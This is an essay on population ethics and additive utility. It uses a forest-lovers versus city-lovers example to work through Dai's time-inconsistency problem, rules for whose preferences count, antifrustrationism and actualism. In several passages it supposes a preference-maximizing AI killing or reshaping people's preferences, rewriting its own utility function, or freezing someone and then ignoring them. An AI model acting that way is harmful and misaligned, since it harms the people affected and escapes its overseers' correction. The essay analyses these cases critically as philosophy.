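# Path-Dependent Preferences over Populations of Minds and Additive Utility

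## The question and the concepts it needs

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different individuals, or different numbers of individuals, exist. Most theories in the field rank outcomes by how well the lives in them go. For someone who also wants to respect what those individuals value, adding or removing individuals changes whose values there are to respect. Which of two possible universes looks better may then depend on which one already exists. An additive utility function, which gives each life a number and sums the numbers, seems unable to represent a ranking that changes in this way.

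In a small example of the problem, world P contains 100 minds that love forests and live among them, and world Q contains 100 minds that love cities and live in them. Each forest-lover scores P 10 and Q 2. Each city-lover scores Q 12 and P 1. An observer who cares what minds want ranks P against Q by asking whichever minds exist and adding up their scores.

| Minds who exist | Their total score for P | Their total score for Q |
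|---|---|---|
| 100 forest-lovers | 1,000 | 200 |
| 100 city-lovers | 100 | 1,200 |

So the observer prefers P while P exists and Q once Q exists. The preference changes only because there are different minds to ask. No mind has changed its tastes, and the observer has learned nothing new about forests or cities.

Wei Dai's *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* (2010) raised this problem for preference utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one that best satisfies people's preferences. Dai imagined an AI that sums the preferences of everyone alive when it makes a decision, and noted that its utility function would change with births and deaths. Counting only the preferences of minds that currently exist is one of several possible rules, and the choice among them matters a good deal.

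### Welfare and getting what one wants

Here, a mind is any being whose life can go well or badly for it. Its welfare is how well its life goes for it. A universe's population is the minds in it, together with each mind's values and welfare.

Philosophers have long disagreed about what welfare consists in. Tomasik's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* (2006) describes the utilitarian version of the dispute, which is whether we should care about an organism's happiness and suffering or about fulfilling its desires, whatever they are. Skow's *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire* sets out a desire theory on which the value of a life for the person living it is the sum of the values of its episodes of satisfied desire, minus the sum for its episodes of frustrated desire. Someone who feels cheerful in a city but still wishes for trees does well on the happiness account and less well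 on the desire theory.

Even the link between preference and welfare is open to doubt. In *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, Broome (1993) uses "preference-satisfaction condition" for the claim that one alternative is better for a person than another if and only if she prefers it. One can defend this claim by holding either that welfare just is preference satisfaction or that people happen to prefer what is good for them. The second defense requires weakening the claim, because people make mistakes and lack information.

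The forest and city case is easiest to follow if satisfaction determines welfare, so that a forest-lover among forests has welfare 10 and a city-lover in a city has welfare 12. Forest-lovers give Q a score of 2, but none of them live in Q, so the 2 can't be anyone's welfare there. It is a rating of a world by people who don't live in it, as is the 1 that city-lovers give to P. Some of the trouble comes from mixing these ratings with welfare levels in the same table.

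### An observer's utility is not the welfare it cares about

Economists use "utility" in two ways, and Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, thinks this has done real damage. When they write the value of a society as a function of its members' utilities, they mean the members' wellbeing. In the theory of choice, they mean the value of a function that represents a person's preferences. In this technical sense, one thing has more utility than another for a person exactly when she prefers it. The definition does not imply that it is better for her.

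The observer in the example has a utility function in the technical sense, a numerical score that ranks universes for that observer. De Blanc pointed out in *The Domain of Your Utility Function* (2009) that a utility calculation can use any property of a possible future, such as how many people it contains or how many of them have ice cream, not only the agent's own experiences. One reader of the post offered a test. Your best friend is dying, and you must choose between two pills. With the first, your friend recovers, but you believe for the rest of your life that he died. With the second, he dies, but you believe, happily, that he is well. Most people would presumably choose the first pill, which is hard to explain if they care only about their own state of mind.

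An observer might therefore rank P above Q because they love trees, even though they know that the city-lovers fare better in Q than the forest-lovers do in P. Another observer might care only about welfare. Both have utility functions. The 10 and the 12 describe how other minds fare, and an observer's utility function may or may not depend on them.

The two notions stay apart even when the agent cares only about its own good. A utility function that merely records preferences can take many forms, since any relabelling that keeps the order does equally well. In expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, the numbers carry more information: a gamble's utility is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes, and this makes ratios of utility differences meaningful. It is tempting to conclude that such numbers measure welfare. Broome's reply is that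 someone may quite reasonably prefer one hour of a worthwhile activity for certain to an even chance of two hours or none. If goodness goes by hours, her utility then rises more slowly than her good does. (Broome does think there is a better argument for treating this kind of utility as a measure of wellbeing, from a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. But it takes an argument, and the definition alone doesn't supply one.)

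### Comparing one mind's score with another's

Comparing the forest-lovers' total of 1,000 with the city-lovers' 1,200 assumes that a city-lover's 12 is more than a forest-lover's 10. We can't infer this from preferences alone. If we multiply every forest-lover's scores by ten, to 100 for forests and 20 for cities, each forest-lover's preferences between the two worlds don't change. But the residents of P now give their own world a total of 10,000, while the residents of Q still give theirs 1,200.

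The observer's reversal still occurs after this rescaling. Forest-lovers still all favour P and city-lovers still all favour Q, so the ranking depends on who exists, whether or not scores can be compared between minds. Adding scores across minds does require such comparisons, as does any claim that Q's residents fare better than P's.

Broome examines one attempt to derive interpersonal comparisons from preferences alone. Some economists proposed asking people to rank whole lives, including both circumstances and personality, and hoped that everyone would then agree. Broome doubts that they would. He prefers an academic's life, including the academic's values, to a financial adviser's. He expects a financial adviser to have the opposite preference, and thinks neither of them need be irrational or badly informed. He is sure that interpersonal comparisons are possible, but thinks they must be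 based on something other than preferences.

Population ethics mostly assumes comparability. For example, Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, treat welfare levels as real numbers that can be added. The forest and city case needs the same assumption, because its four scores are on one scale, where 12 is two units more than 10. Without this assumption, the ranking still shifts, but the scores can't be added.

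### Additive and separable rankings

A value function assigns a number to each population, and a better population gets a higher number. Tarsney and Thomas call a ranking additive if some value function of this form represents it:

V(X) = Σ f(wᵢ)

Here X is a population, wᵢ is the welfare of mind i, and the sum runs over every mind in X. The function f, which is the same for every mind, converts a mind's welfare into its contribution to the total. Each mind's contribution therefore depends only on its own welfare.

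A ranking is separable if, for any populations X, Y and Z,

X + Z is better than Y + Z if and only if X is better than Y,

where X + Z is the population made by putting X and Z together. Adding the same group to both sides never reverses the ranking, so one can ignore minds that the choice leaves untouched. Every additive ranking is separable: V(X + Z) equals V(X) + V(Z), the same V(Z) appears on both sides, and it cancels.

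Separability can fail in ordinary choices. *Separability*, a textbook chapter on how values combine, describes a flat-hunter who prefers a central flat of 50 square metres to a beach flat of 40 when both cost £500 a month, but prefers the beach flat when both cost £400. The two flats have the same rent in each comparison, yet the rent affects which one the flat-hunter prefers.

Average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by average welfare, fails in a similar way. Adding a mind with welfare 11 slightly raises the average in world P, where it is 10, but lowers it in world Q, where it is 12. Whether the new life improves the world therefore depends on the welfare of minds it may never affect. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, 2023) restates the standard complaint that the welfare of the ancient Egyptians seems obviously irrelevant to whether someone today should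 have a baby.

Additivity requires a little more than separability. Any two populations must be comparable, and enough repetitions of a small improvement must outweigh a single large one. Broome's example of a ranking that is separable but not additive is leximin, which ranks distributions by the wellbeing of their worst-off person, then by that of the second-worst-off if there is a tie, and so on. It is separable because people whose wellbeing is the same in both distributions can be ignored, but no value function, additive or otherwise, represents it.

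### Total and critical-level utilitarianism

Two additive views matter most for the forest and city case. Under total utilitarianism, f(w) = w, so the value of a population is its total welfare. More people can therefore make up for lower welfare per person. In an example from the survey article *Population Ethics*, a world of 100 people at welfare 10 is exactly as good as a world of 200 people at welfare 5, since both total 1,000.

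Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a constant c for each life:

V(X) = Σ (wᵢ − c)

A new life makes the world better only if its welfare is above c, and total utilitarianism is the special case where c is zero. The usual reason for choosing a positive c is to avoid what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Total utilitarianism implies that for any population of excellent lives, there is a better, much larger population in which every life is barely worth living. If c is above the welfare of those barely worthwhile lives, adding them makes the world worse. The drawback is that adding a life worth living can make the world worse, and adding a few miserable lives can be better than adding a great many good lives whose welfare is below c.

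P and Q each hold 100 minds, so subtracting c for each mind lowers both totals equally, and Q stays ahead by 200. If Q has only 80 city-lovers, the ranking depends on c. P ranks higher on the total view, where c is 0, by 1,000 to 960, but the smaller Q ranks higher when c is 5, by 560 to 500.

On either view, the ranking does not depend on which world already exists. The full-sized Q ranks above P both before and after Q is created, including for a total utilitarian who lives among the forest-lovers.

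An additive value function sums over the minds in the universe it scores. Each row of the table is instead a sum over the minds the observer asks, so these sums do not show that the observer's ranking is additive. The forest-lovers' total of 200 for Q, for example, adds up the opinions of 100 minds that Q does not contain and does not count any city-lover's life.

### Two kinds of path dependence

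"Path-dependent" can mean two different things. In one sense, the observer's ranking of universes depends on who exists. Let U(X; E) be the score of universe X when population E exists, with U(P; P) above U(Q; P) and U(Q; Q) above U(P; Q). The existing population E affects the observer's preference but is not one of the options being ranked.

Broome insists on that semicolon, and one of his examples shows why. Someone's taste for comfort grows with the comfort she already has. When she has 60 units of comfort, she prefers a life with 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement to a life with 40 of comfort and 60 of excitement, but when she has 40 units of comfort, she prefers the second life. Broome shows that scoring each life by the preferences she would have while living it does not determine a single overall ranking, because two formulas can represent her preferences in every circumstance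 equally well and still give different rankings when used this way. With his numbers, the two lives are equal under one formula, and the exciting life ranks higher under the other.

The other kind of path dependence concerns the order in which an agent compares its options. Suppose that, whoever exists, an agent prefers P to Q, Q to a third world R, and R to P. If it compares P with Q first and then compares the winner with R, it ends with R. If it starts with Q and R, it ends with P. The final choice depends on the order even though the agent's preferences stay fixed. Choice theorists call the absence of this effect Path Independence.

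The observer of P and Q need not have this problem. While the forest-lovers exist, the observer can add up their scores for any number of possible worlds and pick the world with the highest total, and the order of comparison does not matter. Order does matter if the observer acts between comparisons, because each act may change who exists and therefore change the next ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes the general danger that a series of choices can serve a person's concerns badly even when each choice seems to serve them well.

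Readers of de Blanc's post discussed the same distinction. One described a traveller who prefers Alaska when in Boston, California when in Alaska, and Boston when in California, and so drives in circles forever. Another replied that preferring Alaska to Boston outright means choosing Alaska wherever one is. If the description of each option includes the starting point, the traveller's preferences no longer form a circle, so an ordinary utility function can represent them.

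### Two questions in one

Whether path-dependent preferences are compatible with an additive utility function is two questions. The first is whether any single consistent score can represent such preferences. If the score takes only universes as its input, the answer seems to be no for the observer of P and Q, since V(P) would have to be both higher and lower than V(Q). Avoiding this contradiction would require changing whose preferences count, what the score applies to, or how much of the shift the observer keeps.

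The other question is whether a consistent score, if there is one, can be additive. A score can be consistent without being additive. Average welfare, for example, gives P a 10 and Q a 12 whichever of them exists, but it isn't additive. An additive value function is always a single score, though, so preferences that have no single score can't have an additive one.

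## Whose preferences count

The observer of P and Q runs into a contradiction by consulting different minds at different times. One way to avoid this is to settle once and for all whose preferences count. Dai considers several rules for this in *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, but each is hard to accept.

### The minds that each universe contains

Dai starts from a question that a user named DanielLC posted in May 2007 on Felicifa, an online forum for utilitarians: if the aim is to make people's preferences and the universe coincide, wouldn't it be much easier to change the preferences than the universe?

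This question is awkward for the residents' rule, which scores each universe by the preferences of the minds that exist in it. P scores 1,000 on this rule, and Q scores 1,200. The forest-lovers' preferences about Q don't count, nor do the city-lovers' preferences about P. The scores stay the same whichever universe exists, so there is no contradiction. They are also additive, and if satisfaction determines welfare, the residents' rule is the same as total utilitarianism.

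The trouble is that an agent in P following such a rule would gain 200 points by killing the forest-lovers and settling city-lovers in new cities. It would gain the same 200 by building the cities and changing the forest-lovers' tastes to match. It might do better still by building nothing and making the forest-lovers so easy to please that each gave the existing forests a 20, which would bring P's score to 2,000. Dai thought that a superintelligent AI with this utility function might well do something like this.

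Dai's own version of the rule sums over everyone who exists at any time in a world's history, so the dead still count. This protects the forest-lovers only slightly. If each dead forest-lover gives the history in which city-lovers take over a 2, that history scores 200 + 1,200 = 1,400, which beats leaving P alone. If each gives it −5, because dying is worse than losing a forest, it scores only 700, which does not. But if the agent creates 130 city-lovers instead of 100, the total rises to 1,060, which again beats leaving P alone.

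Some commenters thought that changing people's tastes might not be so bad. Hal Finney, in the comments on Dai's post, pointed to the long tradition of advice about learning to enjoy life as one finds it, and guessed that there are limits to how far people can be persuaded. Dai replied that an AI which reached those limits would modify people physically. Another commenter, Kutta, objected that the AI can't make people's preferences match the universe by adjusting them if people don't want them adjusted. This objection holds as long as the original preferences still count after the adjustment. They may not count under the residents' rule, since a mind that has learned to love cities may also be glad of the change.

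One possible repair is to be selective about which minds are worth creating. *Upgrading moral theories to include complex values* proposes that a population with complex, human-like values can be better than one with more total welfare whose members want only pleasure or paperclips. The post's author soon ran into a difficulty. Creating humans with a total welfare of 50 seemed better than creating happy animals with a total of 100. But if other animals with a total of −75 were created too, adding the happy animals seemed acceptable and adding the humans seemed bad. The presence of the suffering animals therefore reverses the ranking of the humans and the happy animals. A ranking like this is not separable, so it can't be additive.

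The author later attributed the dissatisfaction to confusing the choice of whom to create with the replacement of someone who already exists. The author would rather create a person who will experience 100 units of utility over a lifetime than one who will experience 95. But if the second person were already alive, with most of those 95 units still to come, the author would oppose killing them to make room for the first. Similarly, many people would presumably say that Q may be the better world to put on an empty planet, but that this is no reason to destroy P. If the residents' rule depends only on the resulting population, it can't distinguish these two cases, and Q scores 200 points higher than P in both.

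### The minds that exist now

The existing-minds rule scores every universe by the preferences of the minds that exist when the agent makes its choice. The observer was following this rule all along. Under this rule, an agent in P loses 800 points by replacing the forest-lovers, instead of gaining 200. Changing their tastes doesn't help either, because the agent judges that future by the tastes they have today. An agent in Q would protect the cities just as firmly.

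Dai objects that this rule is time-inconsistent, because the agent can foresee making choices later that it would now like to prevent. Suppose that the forest-lovers will die of old age and 100 city-lovers will replace them whatever the agent does. For simplicity, suppose also that each mind's score depends only on whether the land holds forests or cities. The agent will then cut down the forests, because cities will score 1,200 and forests 100. By today's scores, that future is worth only 200.

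The agent could instead rewrite itself today to keep using the forest-lovers' preferences after those minds are gone. The forests would then survive, and that future is worth 1,000 by today's scores, which are the only standard the agent currently has. The rewrite therefore gains 800 points. Even if the city-lovers had only a one in ten chance of appearing, the expected gain would be 80 points, and the rewrite sacrifices nothing the agent now cares about. An agent that can modify itself therefore has a reason to stop using the existing-minds rule as soon as it notices the problem.

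The ranking can also reverse without a complete change of population. If the forest-lovers live on and *n* city-lovers join them, forests score 1,000 + *n* and cities score 200 + 12*n*, so cities score higher once *n* reaches 73. An agent in P that was unable to rewrite itself would therefore have a reason to keep the number of city-lovers at 72 or below, which is an undesirable result for a rule meant to respect preferences.

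Stuart Armstrong proposed what he called a simple hack. The AI would base each decision on how it affects people's current preferences, ignore any changes it makes to those preferences, and count deaths as very bad. If it decided to industrialise a tribe, it would base later decisions on the tribe's new preferences. Justin Shovelain asked what would stop such an AI from immediately changing itself to care only about people's present preferences, which is Dai's problem again. Another commenter pointed out that a cryonically frozen person may have no current preferences, so the AI could freeze someone to save their life and then disregard them. Armstrong agreed that the hack did not work as he had hoped.

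Mitchell Porter made a more basic objection in the comments on Dai's post. He thought that only a badly programmed AI would freeze its preferences in this way. The original utility function, U′(t), varies with time, while the frozen one, U″(t), equals U′(0) at every time t. The two functions can give the same future different values. Porter concluded that "current utility function" is ambiguous when the function depends on time, so it is not obvious that the agent's current utility function favours the change.

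If the future has two periods, with forest-lovers alive in the first and city-lovers alive in the second, the agent's choice depends on how we read "current". On one reading, the agent judges both periods by the forest-lovers' preferences. Keeping the forests throughout then scores 2,000, and switching to cities in the second period scores 1,200, so the agent freezes. On the other reading, it judges each period by the preferences of the minds alive in that period. Keeping the forests then scores 1,000 + 100 = 1,100, and switching scores 1,000 + 1,200 = 2,200, so it doesn't freeze.

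But on the second reading, the agent could score 2,400 by having city-lovers and cities in both periods. This reading amounts to the residents' rule, so it gives the agent the same reason to get rid of the forest-lovers. A reply to Porter also noted that an AI that tried to maximize its score over all time would be considering people who do not exist yet or no longer exist, which the existing-minds rule forbids. Porter therefore seems right that the rule is ambiguous, but resolving the ambiguity doesn't save it.

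### The minds that existed on one date

An agent that freezes its preferences follows the fixed-date rule, which always scores every universe by the preferences of the minds that existed on one chosen date. This removes the inconsistency, because an agent that froze its preferences in P ranks P above Q no matter who exists later.

That score generally isn't additive, because it still sums the forest-lovers' opinions of a universe rather than the lives in it. A sum of additive functions is additive, so the score would be additive if each forest-lover's own scores were, for example because each of them cared about everybody's welfare the way a total utilitarian does.

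Dai was bothered by the arbitrariness of letting the people who happen to be alive at one moment shape the whole future of the universe. If the agent had learned to rewrite itself a generation later, it would have frozen the city-lovers' preferences and favoured cities for ever. Nothing about forests or cities explains the difference. The number of later minds doesn't affect the outcome either. A million city-lovers would together give cities 12 million points and forests 1 million, but an agent that froze in P would still keep the forests.

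A similar problem arises within a single life. The commenter LauraABJ pointed out that a heroin addict really prefers heroin to a normal life while the addiction lasts. If the agent freezes everyone's preferences on a particular day, the outcome depends on what state each person was in that day. Restricting the rule to "unaltered" people living today might exclude some bad cases, but she worried that it would leave no room for people to grow and change.

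Several commenters were nevertheless happy with the fixed-date rule. When Dai asked whether this is the right outcome, wedrifid said yes. Many people alive now have altruistic preferences that take future minds into account, so a rule based on present preferences need not ignore the future. Jimmy wanted the AI to maximize his own utility, which would give others weight to the extent that he cared about them. Giving them any more weight would be cooperation, which is useful because it makes the project more likely to succeed. Kutta thought present people's preferences already include everything worth considering, and that adding anything else would be as arbitrary as adopting the goals of a random paperclip-maximizing AI.

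MugaSofer did not endorse the idea that human morality amounts to preference utilitarianism, but thought that anyone who did could safely use human preferences from one point in time. Presumably humans would not want to create minds with very different values if doing so obliged them to respect those values.

Later minds therefore get only what the present ones grant them. The forest-lovers in the example grant them nothing, since they give cities a 2 however many city-lovers there will be. Wedrifid probably wouldn't count that as an objection, because he considers utilitarianism naive. But Dai was writing mainly for utilitarians (though he said in the comments that he isn't one), and for them it is a serious objection. So much of the disagreement is about utilitarianism, and only secondarily about freezing.

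### Every mind that could exist

Dai's post ends with a suggestion based on the economist Robin Hanson's approach to moral philosophy, which is to try to take everyone's preferences into account, including those of people who lived in the past, will live in the future, or could exist but never do. The advantage of this all-possible-minds rule is that the set of possible minds doesn't change when somebody is born or dies, so if the weights stay fixed there is no inconsistency over time and no special date to choose. But the weights still have to be chosen, and Dai asked whether the AI is supposed to add up every logically possible utility function with equal weight.

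A commenter called RobinZ replied that equal weights would cancel out. For example, a possible city-lover gives Q 12 and P 1, and a possible mind with exactly opposite preferences gives Q −12 and P −1, so together they contribute 0 to each world. Every other utility function also cancels with its opposite, so all universes tie. This happens whenever each function has the same weight as its opposite, even if the weights aren't all equal. Dai agreed and said he had asked the question to show that Hanson's solution was incomplete.

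Hanson answered that this makes the proposal "impotent" without making it wrong. To break the tie, he would prefer to create the creatures that existing creatures want to exist, and then satisfy the new creatures' preferences. This gives a definite answer, but it makes the outcome depend on who already exists. If forest-lovers like the company of other forest-lovers, the agent in P will create more of them and plant more trees, while in Q it may do the reverse.

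The other option is to use unequal weights. Hanson called his version of utilitarianism "dealism" because he thinks of morality as carrying out an implicit deal, and the question is how many creatures the deal covers. He was wary of excluding any creature that has existed or could exist, because someone who starts by excluding possible creatures may then exclude future ones, then animals, then people who don't share Western values, until only friends and colleagues are left.

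Dai asked why a deal would give any weight to those who have little to offer in return. Hanson answered that deals can be lopsided, and that creatures get weight both because they have something to offer and because others who have something to offer care about them. Another commenter, mattnewport, replied that chickens have little to offer him except their flesh and can't threaten him, so on this view he could ignore their preferences. He said this sounded more like might makes right than utilitarianism. Merely possible minds have even less to offer than chickens, since they can offer nothing at all, so any weight they get must come from actual minds who care about them. A commenter named wedrifid said something similar in defence of the fixed-date rule.

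A narrower proposal would leave most possible minds out. As *Mistakes with nonexistent people* puts it, people who won't exist under any of our choices are irrelevant. We might then count everyone who exists under at least one option. For a choice between P and Q, this means counting both the forest-lovers and the city-lovers:

- P scores 1,000 + 100 = 1,100.
- Q scores 200 + 1,200 = 1,400.

Q wins whichever world the agent starts in, so the ranking no longer depends on who exists. But it now changes with the other worlds the agent could create. Suppose the agent could also create R, a desert world with 100 desert-lovers, who give R 10, P 8 and Q 1, and nobody else gives R anything. P now scores 1,900, Q 1,500 and R 1,000. Adding R as an option has put P ahead of Q, even though R itself comes last.

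### Preferences as debts

The rules so far treat the satisfaction of a new mind's preferences as a gain. Peter Singer, a leading preference utilitarian, compared preferences to debts. It is good to pay a debt you have, but there is nothing good about taking on a new debt just to pay it. New debts may even be bad, since you might fail to pay them.

In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) argues for a similar view, which he calls antifrustrationism. It holds that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference. In his words, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Antifrustrationism*, "we have obligations to make preferrers satisfied, but no obligations to make satisfied preferrers". Worlds are ranked only by how much frustration they contain, and less is better.

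To apply this to P and Q, we need to know how far each mind is from having everything it wants. Suppose a forest-lover would rate its perfect world 11 and a city-lover would rate its own 15. Each resident of P is then 1 short of full satisfaction, and each resident of Q is 3 short. P scores −100 and Q scores −300, which reverses the order given by the residents' rule. An agent in P has no reason to bring in city-lovers, and it can't improve the world by adding easily pleased minds either, since a perfectly satisfied newcomer adds 0 to the score.

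The debt view gives a single additive score, because each mind contributes minus its own frustration, whatever happens to the others. If everyone's perfect world scores the same number m, someone with welfare w contributes w − m. The debt view is then critical-level utilitarianism with the critical level set at the best life anyone could have.

On the debt view, even a perfect life contributes nothing, and any other life makes the world worse unless it does enough good for somebody else. A person who loves their life but never learns to play the piano as well as they wanted counts as a small loss. So no happy life is worth starting for its own sake, though it might satisfy the preferences of parents who want a child. An empty planet scores 0, higher than both P and Q. Singer rejected the debt view because it would make voluntary human extinction a good outcome. The online encyclopedia Cliffipedia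 reports a similar criticism, that the view ranks an empty world above one whose inhabitants have moderate pleasure and minor suffering.

A defender of Fehige can reply that nobody on an empty planet is missing anything. The same is true of an empty planet that could have held 100 perfectly contented people, yet many would think something is lost there. The debt view also gives the agent in P some reason to kill the forest-lovers, since their deaths would remove 100 points of frustration. The only reason not to is their preference for staying alive, if the agent counts it.

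Singer's *Practical Ethics* instead took what he called the prior-existence view, on which it is wrong to kill people who exist but not wrong to leave new people uncreated, even when their lives would be worth living. This is closer to what most people believe, but it is hard to turn into a ranking. If creating someone with a decent life is exactly as good as creating nobody, and so is creating someone with a wonderful life, then the two lives must be equally good to create. Yet surely the wonderful one is better, and a single ranking can't include all three judgements.

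### Verdicts that depend on what the agent does

Some philosophers have responded by letting the verdict depend on which choice is made. Imagine an agent on an empty planet that can create P, create Q or do nothing. If it creates P, the forest-lovers will approve, and if it creates Q, the city-lovers will. If it does nothing, nobody will exist to object.

Actualism here is the view that only the interests of actual people matter morally. "Actual" includes people who will exist in the future, whereas under the existing-minds rule the agent would have nobody to consult while the planet was empty. Hare (2007), in *Voices from another world*, argues that actualism has absurd consequences when the agent's choice affects who will exist. He distinguishes strong actualism, which judges every option by its effects on the people who exist given what the agent actually does, from weak actualism, which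 judges each option by its effects on the people who would exist if the agent chose it.

Both versions need a way to compare existence with non-existence. Spencer, in *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission*, assumes that a world where someone has a happy life is better for that person than a world without them, and that a world where they have a miserable life is worse. The usual objection is that nothing can be better or worse for someone who doesn't exist. Spencer replies that an actual person can prefer a world where they never existed, even though they would have no preferences there, and that such a world can similarly serve their actual interests better. The forest-lovers did something similar whenever they scored Q.

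Spencer then considers several choices about creating people who affect nobody else. Joy would have a happy life, Misery a miserable one, and Equalmisery a life exactly as miserable as Misery's. Strong actualism gives these verdicts:

| The agent's options | If it takes the first option | If it takes the second option |
|---|---|---|
| Create P, or create Q | It ought to create P | It ought to create Q |
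| Create Joy, or create nobody | It ought to create Joy | Either is permissible |
| Create Misery, or create nobody | It ought to create nobody | Either is permissible |
| Create Misery, or create Equalmisery | It ought to create Equalmisery | It ought to create Misery |

Spencer thinks the verdicts on Joy are right. Most people believe that we do nothing wrong by not creating a happy person, and strong actualism explains why. The agent is obligated to create Joy only if it does create her, so it can never violate that obligation.

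The verdicts on Misery are much less attractive. If the agent creates her, she has a complaint, and the agent acted wrongly. If the agent doesn't create her, she isn't actual, so under strong actualism, creating her would have been permissible. The agent still can't create her and comply with strong actualism, but it seems strange that creating her is permissible only if nobody does it.

The choice between Misery and Equalmisery is worse, because whichever the agent creates, it ought to have created the other. In a passage that Spencer quotes, Hare observes that the agent knows in advance that whatever it does will be what it ought not to do. Krister Bykvist makes the same complaint in *Violations of Normative Invariance* (2007). A right act is always available, but this is "cold comfort" because the agent cannot act in any way that would comply with the theory.

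Bykvist's title refers to normative invariance, the principle that whether an act is right or wrong does not depend on whether the agent performs it. All four rows of the table violate it. Broome thinks it is very implausible that what one ought to do depends on what one does, and that this implication alone casts severe doubt on actualism. Bykvist also describes a practical problem. If an act's status depends on whether you will perform it, you need to know what you will do before you can apply the theory, and by then you no longer need its guidance.

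One reply is that violating invariance may be harmless on its own. According to Gustafsson's *Is Objective Act Consequentialism Satisfiable* (2019), such violations "need not be very worrying" if it remains possible to comply with the theory. Bykvist himself defends the possibility of an act's status varying in this way. This reply works fairly well for P and Q, since an agent that creates either one does what it ought to do. But an agent that hasn't yet decided still gets no help in choosing between them. The reply doesn't help at all with Misery and Equalmisery, where compliance is impossible.

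Under weak actualism, whether an act is permissible doesn't depend on whether the agent does it. The agent may create Q because the city-lovers who would then exist would prefer Q to the alternatives. It may create P for the corresponding reason, and it may also create nobody. Creating Misery when it could create nobody is wrong whether or not it does so, because she would object if she existed. But weak actualism is very permissive about minds that would be glad to exist. Suppose the agent could create S, a swamp world with 100 minds who give it 1 and every other world 0. They would prefer S to Q, where they don't exist, so creating S is as permissible as creating Q, where each mind has a welfare of 12.

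Spencer prefers a third version, stable actualism, which has two tests. An option must be best by the interests of those who actually exist, and also by the interests of those who would exist if the agent chose it. If any options pass both tests, they are the only permissible ones. Creating Misery fails the second test even when nobody creates her. The two verdicts on Joy and the two on P and Q do not change.

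Spencer derives this from the general principle that a fact can make an act permissible only if the fact would still hold if the agent performed the act. Misery's absence makes creating her look harmless, but creating her would end her absence. Beliefs can work the same way. Someone may have good evidence that they would make a good politician, but believing it would itself be strong evidence that they wouldn't. They don't seem entitled to the belief, however good the evidence was beforehand. The principle doesn't settle what to do about Misery and Equalmisery, since neither option passes both tests. Spencer is open to saying that both options are wrong.

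A further difficulty appears when the agent makes one choice after another. Gustafsson (2024), in *The Need for Merely Possible People*, combines the claim that only actual people count with total utilitarianism. In his first case, the agent can stop at once, which leaves Alice alone with a welfare of 3. Or it can continue, which guarantees that Bob will exist too, and then choose between two outcomes:

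- Alice has 2 and Bob has 5.
- Alice has 4 and Bob has 1.

If the agent continued, both of them would count, so it would choose the first outcome, with a total of 7 instead of 5. The agent knows this in advance, and it also knows that it will stop, so only Alice counts now. Stopping gives her 3 and continuing would give her 2, so the theory tells the agent to stop. But continuing and then picking the second outcome would have given Alice 4. The agent has followed the theory at every step, yet the only person who counts according to the theory is worse off than she could have been.

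Gustafsson's second case avoids the possible objection that the comparison is unfair to Bob, who would have counted if the agent had continued. If the agent stops, Alice exists alone with 2. If it continues, it must choose between giving Alice 1 and Bob 7, or leaving Alice alone with 3. It would choose the first option for its total of 8, so it stops now to spare Alice the drop to 1. Alice ends up with 2 when she could have had 3, and no one else gains, because she is the only person who exists in either outcome.

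This is much like Dai's time inconsistency, since in both cases the agent's later choices will serve people who don't count now. Perhaps the agent should choose the first step of the best available plan, whether or not it will carry out the rest. This avoids the problem in the second case, but not in the first. There the agent would continue, hoping to give Alice 4, and then find that the theory requires it to give her 2, when stopping would have given her 3. Gustafsson adds a third choice to construct a case in which the prescribed steps lead to Alice alone at −1, although she could have been alone at 1.

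Gustafsson concludes that ignoring merely possible people leaves actual people worse off. His argument is a good reason to reject the theories he tests, but it doesn't establish how much weight merely possible people should get, which Hanson's proposal left open. Bykvist and Campbell (2020) think we can make sense of our obligations about having children without giving merely possible beings any weight. In *Persson's Merely Possible Persons*, they criticize the philosopher Ingmar Persson's claim that non-existence is worse for such beings than a good life would be.

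## Values that refer to other minds' values

So far the forest-lovers have cared only about what sort of world there is. Most people also care about other people, and often want those people to get what they want. *The Domain of Your Utility Function* allows a utility function to depend on another mind's satisfaction. But if my score for a universe depends on yours, and yours depends on mine, neither of us can work out our score first. Even after an observer has settled whose preferences count, there may be no scores to add up.

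### Two minds

One of the two puzzles in *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue* is about Romeo and Juliet, a couple as fond of spaghetti as they are of one another. Each has a happiness meter on the belly under thin clothes, presumably so that the other can read it. Let Romeo's private score u₁ be the score he would give an outcome if he thought only of his own plate, and let his full score V₁ also include what he gains from Juliet's happiness. Juliet's scores are u₂ and V₂. Then

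V₁ = u₁ + aV₂

V₂ = u₂ + bV₁

where a is the weight Romeo puts on Juliet's full score and b is the weight she puts on his. Substituting the second equation into the first gives V₁ = u₁ + au₂ + abV₁, and therefore

V₁ = (u₁ + au₂) / (1 − ab)

V₂ = (u₂ + bu₁) / (1 − ab)

If the private scores are 10 and 4 and both weights are 0.5, the full scores are 16 and 12. Romeo and Juliet could also approach these scores by reacting to each other in rounds. They start at 10 and 4, and in each round they each add half of the other's previous score to their own private score. This gives 12 and 9 after the first round, 14.5 and 10 after the second, and 15 and 11.25 after the third.

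If both weights are 2, the formula gives −6 and −8. These numbers satisfy the equations, since 10 + 2 × (−8) = −6, but two people who love each other and are enjoying their dinner should not both come out miserable. If more spaghetti raises Romeo's private score to 11, both full scores fall. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, call this solution absurd. They quote the economist David Pearce, who pointed out that no plausible process of adjustment leads to it. As Romeo and Juliet react to each other, their scores go to 18 and 24, then 58 and 40, then 90 and 120, and keep growing without limit.

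When ab = 1, there is usually no solution. For example, if both weights are 1, Romeo's equation becomes V₁ = 14 + V₁, which no number satisfies.

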